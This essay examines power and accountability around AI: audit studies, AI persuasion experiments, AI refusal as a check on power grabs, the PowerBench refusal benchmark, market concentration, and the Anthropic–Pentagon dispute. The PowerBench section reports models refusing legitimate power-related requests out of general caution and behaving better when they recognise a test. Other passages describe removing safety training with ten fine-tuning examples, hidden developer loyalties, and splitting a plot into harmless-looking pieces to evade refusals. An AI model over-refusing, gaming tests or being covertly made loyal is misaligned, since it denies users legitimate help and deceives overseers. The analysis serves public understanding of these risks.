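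The audits most likely worked through shame and the fear of losing votes, since village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen money often had to return it in public. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimated that missing spending fell to about 6 per cent there, though he did not assign the election dates at random.

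Even when an audit was guaranteed, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or improper tenders, which seldom prove theft, so the chance of punishment was still fairly low.

Officials seem to have found another way to benefit. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, and the project head's relatives were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes this as a shift to corruption that audits have trouble detecting. Olken is more cautious, because officials who expected an audit might have hired relatives they trusted to do good work. He still thinks favouritism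 is more likely, because villagers with many other social connections gained no similar advantage and officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs.

Olken also tested supervision by villagers. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending hardly changed. Theft of wages fell, but theft of materials did not. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their pay, while any villager could leave questions about materials to someone else.

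### A lottery for auditing mayors

In Brazil, the most important sanction came from the courts. The federal government began choosing municipalities for audits by public lottery in 2003, and had audited 1,949 of them by early 2015. Teams of ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two in each place, and the government published their reports and sent copies to other federal bodies that could take action. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities under audit at the same time, and found 8 per cent less corruption in those that the lottery had also chosen before. Audits in Indonesia had a larger effect, cutting missing spending by about 30 per cent, but Olken measured how officials behaved when they knew an audit was coming. Avis and colleagues measured what remained of an audit's effect years later, when municipalities with and without an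 earlier audit faced the same odds of another.

An earlier audit raised the likelihood of legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20 per cent. Where local media could report on audits, each additional audited neighbour also reduced a municipality's corruption by 7.5 per cent. To separate the possible causes, Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors respond to voters and courts, and attributed 72 per cent of the reduction to fear of legal consequences. The lottery did not randomise those consequences, so the 72 per cent estimate, unlike the 8 per cent reduction itself, depends on the model's assumptions.

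Legal penalties also help with the last-term problem that Barro identified, since a mayor who is barred from running again can still face prosecution. Avis and colleagues simulated a 10 per cent increase in the chance of an audit and found that it reduced corruption by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors. They contrast Brazil with Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits. Reports published there just before elections reduced corruption only temporarily.

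Nobody elects the head of an AI company, so the Brazilian sanction is easier to copy than the Indonesian one. A law that makes frontier developers pay for audits gets them inspected, but how much it deters them depends on who receives the report and what they can do about it.

### AI systems as persuaders

Auditors and voters decide partly by listening to arguments, so accountability may suffer if one side becomes much better at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first two, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated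 to politics.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more if they did well against the AI. To coach them, Hackenburg and colleagues let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. None of the 275 persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

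The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. In the last experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

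These results apply to written conversation, where human debaters can't use skills that depend on being heard or seen. Participants also heard from only one side and gave their second rating straight after the chat, whereas voters hear from rivals and have time to change their minds again. If every campaign had an equally good system, much of the advantage might cancel out. But a developer that kept its most persuasive system for itself or its political allies would have ideological power that few rivals could match.

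### Refusal as a substitute for mutiny

A politician who wants to use such a system on voters needs it to cooperate, just as earlier rulers needed soldiers and officials to. Some people therefore hope that AI models could take over the role of the soldier who won't shoot or the clerk who won't falsify the count.

Suppose an illegal order needs twenty officials, each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that somebody refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If copies of a single AI model do all twenty jobs and all respond alike, the chance is only 10 per cent. To offer the same protection, that model would have to refuse 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for each official. Identical copies would, however, avoid the coordination problem that Singh found among officers.

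Anthropic adopts this reasoning in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also forbids Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. OpenAI's published rules are less specific about coups but say that its models should not erode participation in civic life.

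Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse tasks but not to sabotage legitimate efforts to oversee or retrain it. This restriction is useful because a model that resisted correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. It also means a company could retrain a model that refused. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

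### What models do when people ask for power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to 576 requests that would shift power. The requests are of three kinds. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, someone else loses power but the user does not gain it. In power grabbing, the user takes power from someone else. In one power-grabbing request, a new graduate wants to become the sole licensing officer of a national research archive, a post that would replace a vote by all the archive's contributors.

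The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests for self-empowerment, 14.5 per cent for disempowerment and 23.6 per cent for power grabbing. Every model's refusal rates followed this order, but the average across the three kinds of request ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent depending on the model. Refusal of power grabs rose from 13.8 per cent when one person would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. The models refused users who were already dominant slightly more often than newcomers, but the difference was too small to detect within any single kind of request.

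Martorell and colleagues also repeated the requests with different users, targets and languages.

- **Who asks:** When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power. They rose by less for sensitive requests that had nothing to do with power.
- **Who is affected:** Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take it from others. When nobody lost power, they favoured American users. American and Chinese models did not differ in this, and the gaps were small. In comparisons between the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.
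- **Which language:** Each model refused more in some languages than in others, but the models had different patterns, so the average rates for the eight languages were within 5 points of each other.

A higher refusal rate is not always better, because none of the requests involved harmful or illegal methods and applying for a powerful job is usually legitimate. The test measures reluctance but can't show whether a model distinguishes an ambitious graduate from a would-be dictator. Part of that reluctance is general caution, since models that refused many power-related requests also tended to refuse the sensitive requests that didn't shift power.

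David Guzman Piedrahita and co-authors examined the models' opinions more directly. They gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes, asked for their views of world leaders, and asked them to name role models. The models generally favoured democratic values and leaders, but they rated authoritarian leaders more favourably when the questions were in Mandarin. They also often named authoritarian figures as role models, even when the question was not about politics. Approval of democracy on a questionnaire is weak evidence that a model, or a general, would refuse to help someone undermine it.

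### From a test to a palace

Martorell and colleagues measured only the first reply to each request, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, the models refused less often on average with it switched on. A real user can also rephrase a request. If each version had an independent 59 per cent chance of getting help with a power grab against a whole society, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. That probably overstates the danger, since a model may refuse some requests however the user words them. But a careful plotter could also divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, such as a staff list, a duty roster and a press release. Some models can also often tell when they are being tested, and may behave better then.

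A developer has much more control over a model than a user does. It writes the instructions the model receives before any conversation starts, and it can train the model further. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, working as ordinary customers, removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A developer could also give a model a secret loyalty that outsiders' tests would probably miss. PowerBench tested models through a commercial service, so its results describe what customers get. To find out how a company's internal models respond to its managers, a tester would need access to those models and a list of the people who can retrain them.

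## Measurements of who controls AI today

Companies do not disclose who can retrain their models, but outsiders can estimate who supplies, owns and pays for the resources those models need. Some firms design chips, others manufacture them, cloud companies install them in data centres, and developers use them to train models and sell access to customers. A company may dominate one of these layers and have little presence in the next, so no single percentage describes control over AI.

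### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that its chips provide over 60 per cent of all AI computing power. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power sold by five leading designers at 65.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 22 per cent, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the rest. These estimates convert every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on its specified peak speed, which may differ from its speed in actual use.

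Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Chip designers send their plans to foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies. According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC took 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its share was 2.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent. The three largest Chinese foundries together had 8.5 per cent, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to the Taiwanese news report *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (UDN, 2026).

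These figures cover chips for phones and televisions as well as AI. They probably understate TSMC's importance for AI, because it makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. They also leave out the foundries' suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need.

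Nvidia depends on a few buyers. Its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, now design their own chips.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The 2023 US Merger Guidelines classify a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

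For the foundries in the second quarter of 2026, the five largest shares give

72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² ≈ 5,346.

TrendForce lists revenues but not shares for the next five firms. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that the ten firms together had 96.5 per cent of the market, so the whole market was worth about $55.4 billion. Each of the next five therefore had between 0.8 and 2.3 per cent, and together they add about 8 to the index. The remaining small firms can add at most about 3. The index is therefore close to 5,355, which is three times the American threshold and higher than the 5,000 that a market divided equally between two firms would score.

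TSMC alone accounts for 98 per cent of that score. Defining the market as only the most advanced chips would raise the score, while including companies that manufacture their own designs, such as Intel, would lower it.

### Data centres and cloud computing

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 25 per cent, mostly in chips it designed itself, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at over 100,000 chips in 2024, a small fraction of the millions of chips that separate China from the American companies.

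Revenue from renting out computers is spread more widely. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 each (ChannelNews, *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*, 2026). A year earlier the top three had 29, 20 and 13 per cent, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their combined share fell from 63 to 61 per cent, after rising slightly in each of the two previous years. Synergy's published shares for 2026 give an HHI of about 1,340, and the many smaller firms would add little, so this market is below the American threshold.

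Ownership of AI chips became more concentrated in 2024 and 2025, while cloud revenue became slightly less concentrated in the following year. The two measures cover different things as well as different periods. Meta owns a huge number of chips but has no cloud business, and AI accounts for only about a third of cloud revenue, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). New firms have also entered the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX made Synergy's top ten for the first time.

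### The developers' share of computing power

Most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power each of five leading developers used in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
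| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The intervals overlap too much to say with confidence whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power. OpenAI's figure is one of the more reliable ones because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could draw. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the company's computing goes to its AI laboratory rather than to cloud customers or choosing adverts.

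The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a tentative analysis from May, estimates that chips equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide, depending on how long installation takes. On those figures, the five developers' combined share is between 38 and 51 per cent. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems and scientific work.

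OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing power could grow quickly. Epoch AI supposes that the two companies together have 20 per cent and expand a third faster than the world as a whole. They would then have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. But they could sustain that growth only if other users gave up capacity or the industry built much faster. The industry was already spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output.

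### Capital and customers

That spending takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies leading the construction, so a developer without such a partner needs very large amounts of outside funding. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. According to Crunchbase, which tracks start-up investment, OpenAI and Anthropic received about 14 per cent of the world's venture funding in 2025. Venture funding figures leave out what cloud companies spend from their own profits. Some of the money also returns to the investor, because a cloud company can invest in a developer that then rents its chips.

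Lenders and outside investors may also have some influence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centres it credits to technology companies belong partly to site developers or investors, and that others serve as collateral for loans. Nobody outside the deals knows what these investors could demand if an AI company ran short of money.

Figures for distribution to users are the poorest of any layer. Google's Gemini app reached a billion users in the third quarter of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), and OpenAI serves around one billion people. We cannot calculate market shares from these counts, because many people use both and a person who asks one question a month may count the same as someone who asks fifty a day. Google also reported that outside software sent or received almost 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute through its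 models. Token counts are a better measure of activity, but calculating shares from them would require matching figures from competitors.

User counts also don't show who controls access to users. Google can put its model into its search engine and Android phones, and Meta can put one into WhatsApp. OpenAI and Anthropic have no phone or search engine of comparable reach, and they reach many business customers through other companies' clouds. These cloud arrangements can change quickly. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

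### Who controls the companies

At each leading American AI developer, a few people or bodies can choose the directors. The figures below come from company filings, announcements and press reports, mostly from 2025, and later share sales may have changed them.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the board | Other important stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes | Public shareholders, most with one vote per share or none |
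| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes | Public shareholders, who own most of the company |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 per cent of the shares in October 2025 | Microsoft, about 27 per cent at the same date |
| Anthropic | A trust whose members own no Anthropic shares | Google, about 14 per cent in early 2025, and Amazon, neither with votes |
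| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, with about 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes before it bought xAI | Employees and private investors |

Founders can control a company without owning most of it because some of their shares carry extra votes. Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta, but his special shares carry ten votes each. Other shareholders who dislike a decision on AI can sell their shares, which may lower the price, but they cannot remove him. Of the seven accountability mechanisms that Grant and Keohane list, market accountability still constrains such a founder, but hierarchical accountability barely does.

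Votes give only formal power. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they own most of the chips it uses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes part of his own position to chance. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he told an interviewer he was uneasy about power having concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", though his unease does not constrain him.

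### What governments can withhold

The United States can block exports of Nvidia's chips, and its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. China's share of AI computing power has fallen under these controls, but they have also had a downside for the United States. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China when tighter rules interrupted Nvidia's sales there in 2025, and by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export a more advanced chip, the H200. Frequent use of export controls gives a government's rivals more reason to build substitutes.

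China's strongest leverage is over materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which chipmaking equipment and many other machines need. In October 2025 it announced strict export licensing for them, then suspended much of it in November as part of a truce with Washington. China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated that Chinese data centres of all kinds accounted for a quarter of data-centre electricity use worldwide in 2024, compared with 45 per cent for American ones. China's share of that electricity is far larger than its 5 per cent share of AI computing power, which suggests that it lacks advanced chips more than energy.

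The European Union has few frontier developers but about 450 million consumers, and its AI law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A company can avoid the law by leaving the European market, so the threat of fines depends on how much the company wants to sell there. Europe also has influence through ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but the Dutch government issues the export licences and has often restricted sales to China under American pressure. European data centres used about 15 per cent of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide in 2024, and high electricity prices make it harder to attract more of them.

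### How secure is the lead?

The evidence so far suggests that power over AI is concentrating, but the market for models is still competitive. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. In 2024, first place passed from OpenAI to Anthropic in March, back to OpenAI in April and to Google in August. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding tasks but still a contender. A developer that expects to lose its lead within months can hardly use it to dictate terms to customers or governments.

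Public rankings of AI models are a limited measure of power. They cover only models that developers have made available, so a company could be further ahead with a model it keeps for itself. They also record a change of leader even when the new leader is only slightly better and the old one catches up with its next release. The lead has mostly passed among a few large American companies, so frequent changes show that these companies compete hard with each other, but not that others can compete with them.

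Open-weight models are the main challenge from outside that group. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year. If a three-month lag persisted, a developer could not hold back an ability for long, and a customer who lost access to one company's model could usually find an adequate substitute. The three-month estimate may understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Running a large model also still takes expensive chips, and the companies that publish the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, could stop doing so.

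Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. This fall of more than 280-fold has given many small firms and poorer users access to abilities that only a few companies could once provide. But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, not for the best model available. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

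The turnover and the short lag are good evidence that no single developer is pulling far ahead in AI. In the earlier model's terms, diffusion has been strong enough to keep public leads short. They are much weaker evidence against concentration in the industry as a whole, because nearly all of the competing developers, open or closed, still need chips from a small number of designers and factories. When more developers compete for the same chips, the chip suppliers may even gain.

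### Why a market share is not power

Market share can overstate the power of a company whose customers can easily leave, and understate the power of a firm with a tiny share if nobody else makes what it sells. An HHI calculated for one layer also misses a company's presence in other layers. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains models, reaches a billion users through its own app and holds a stake in a competitor, but it counts in the foundry index only through what it pays TSMC. None of these indices covers governments, universities or the public.

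In 2025, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a measure that would include them. It starts from Robert Dahl's view that power is a relation between two actors, so a company has no single amount of power, only power over particular others. For each pair, A and B, the index would record six things:

- **Bases:** the resources A can draw on, such as money, data or chips.
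- **Means:** how A uses them to influence B, for example by passing a law or refusing a contract.
- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect.
- **Degree:** how much A changes the probability of each action.
- **Cost to A:** what it costs A to exert the influence.
- **Cost to B:** what it costs B to go along with A or to resist.

In the case of Google's power over Anthropic, the base is Google's chips, and the means would be raising the price or declining to renew a contract. The scope might include when Anthropic releases its next model. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a delay is normally 10 per cent but rises to 40 per cent when Google threatens to withhold chips, the degree of power is 30 percentage points. The threat would also be expensive for Google, which would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. Anthropic has other suppliers. It rents chips from Amazon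 and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A table of market shares would not show that each additional supplier makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse Google.

The last item on the list, the cost to B, needs a clearer definition. Kim and colleagues describe it in one place as the cost of complying and in another as the cost of refusing. A higher cost of refusing makes B more likely to give in, while a higher cost of complying makes B less likely to.

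The proposal covers four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It would produce a profile of each group's power, a set of scores for each pair of groups and a written report. Experts from all four groups would choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys, so that well-known participants could not dominate the discussion. The aim is to track changes in power over time. The paper does not treat equal power as the ideal, since governments should have more power than companies over what becomes law.

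The index has been designed, but nobody has calculated a score with it. The paper still concludes that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, citing cheaper hardware, growing private investment and widely available capable models. Only the investment clearly supports that conclusion, because cheaper hardware and widely available models could just as well help a university or a campaign group. Treating the technology sector as one actor would also hide relations like the one between Google and Anthropic, although the paper allows for dividing the sector further.

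### How decision makers see their own influence

Another approach is to ask people with power how much they think they have. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues sent tailored questionnaires to 12 decision makers in universities, government, business and civil society. The questionnaires took about 15 minutes and mixed open questions with ratings from 1 to 5, including a rating of the respondent's own influence on how their institution is run.

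Most respondents felt able to bring about change in their organisation, even in a national senate and a large religious congregation. People with less seniority or in more complex institutions reported feeling similarly empowered. But a policy researcher at an AI institute reported minimal influence there, and a senator said he had little influence over the people he worked with. Several respondents said that an external shock makes change easier, and a rabbi described how the pandemic forced his congregation to rework centuries of tradition within days.

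Nearly all of them said that stakeholders could contact them, but few had regular dealings with interest groups outside their institution. One public servant would not answer most questions and asked for complete anonymity, but still said that the public could reach him or her. Mackenzie and colleagues see a conflict here between what the rules expect of officials and what officials can safely do. The case also shows that powerful people's own accounts of how accessible they are make weak evidence, because the public may see it differently.

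The study is too small and too mixed to show how people inside AI companies rate their influence. All 12 respondents worked in North America or Europe, and they included a rabbi and a senator as well as AI specialists. The abstract mentions twelve portraits, but the text contains ten, and the paper does not publish the ratings. Self-ratings also measure only how much influence people feel they have, and measuring their real influence would require checking which decisions they had changed. The scientific director of a research institute feared that people might not be able to control AI smarter than themselves and were racing ahead anyway. Someone can be confident of their influence at work and still feel unable to affect the direction of the field.

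### Where the figures run out

Of the layers with usable figures, chip manufacturing is clearly the most concentrated, followed by chip design. Voting power at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX is even more concentrated. Leadership in frontier models is contested, and so, to a lesser degree, is cloud computing. Ownership of AI chips is in between, because five companies hold most of them but all except Meta compete to rent them out.

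No good data exist on how much people use each company's models or rely on the models' answers. Investment data show who invested but seldom which promises came with the money. Most contracts between developers and their chip suppliers are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice a cloud company must give before cutting off a developer, or whether it may do so because it objects to how the developer's models are used.

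## Cases of power over AI being used to gain or keep power

Customers, like suppliers, can cut off an AI developer. In February 2026 the United States government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and told military contractors to stop all dealings with the company, because Anthropic would not change its terms on military use. The lawsuits that followed made many of both sides' emails and memos public, so this is an unusually well-documented case of an actor using its power over an AI company to get its way.

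Governments often drop suppliers, and companies often lobby or buy other companies, without gaining lasting power. A case is useful as evidence only if we know which resource the actor used, which decision it wanted to influence, and whether that decision changed. The actor's conduct may also have an innocent explanation.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, still gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the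 department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

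The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, that described Anthropic as a hostile party. On 4 March, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The department argued that commanders must be able to rely on their tools for any lawful task, and that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026) made the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepted that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over its lawful uses. WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman had said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in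 weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the department had no plans to do either thing Anthropic prohibited, and the dispute was about who had the right to decide.

Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

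Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. The cases came out in opposite ways.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the department used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whom the law covers | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may deny, disrupt or manipulate a system |
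| Early ruling | Blocked the government's measures in March | Refused in April to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism? | Yes | No |

Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press, and Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic on that basis violated the First Amendment. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her order leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

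In Washington, the federal court's majority decided that Anthropic's motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) adds that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

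On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It objected that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which would cover nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The objection is strong, since every software company controls what its product does. On 18 November, the government opposed the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

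The court had not decided by 20 November, when Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two in Lin's account.

The government removed Anthropic as a supplier but did not get it to change its terms, though a smaller company might have had to give in. Anthropic had told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

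The effect on other developers may matter more. In January Hegseth had ordered every AI contract with the department to allow any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In selectorate theory, a supporter who is easy to replace has little influence over the leader. Anthropic turned out to be fairly replaceable, though not immediately, since the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

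The appeals court's ruling could also discourage developers from building AI models that refuse illegitimate orders, as a conscientious soldier might. If the ruling stands, the department can exclude a developer's models because the developer is able to build in refusals, which gives other developers a reason to supply more obedient models.

### Who gets access

While one part of the government was removing Claude, other parts wanted Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Mythos is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which helps both people who repair them and people who exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would supply Mythos for defensive work under Project Glasswing, and later gave access to government partners. Anthropic had a good safety reason to restrict access, since an unrestricted release could have helped attackers exploit flaws before anyone had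 time to fix them.

The restriction also gave Anthropic some influence, as deciding who receives a scarce tool would for any company. On 17 April, nine days after the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it around the same time. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Lin later cited the cooperation as a reason to doubt that the government really feared sabotage. Nothing in her account suggests that Anthropic restricted Mythos to gain influence.

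Axios reported in September that OpenAI would similarly give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. A security firm outside such a group has to compete with weaker tools and has no obvious forum for challenging its exclusion.

OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor had a more obvious commercial reason. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several developers' models. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI, and few companies want to supply their best product to a rival. Anthropic had done much the same in 2025, when it cut back access for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was buying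 Windsurf.

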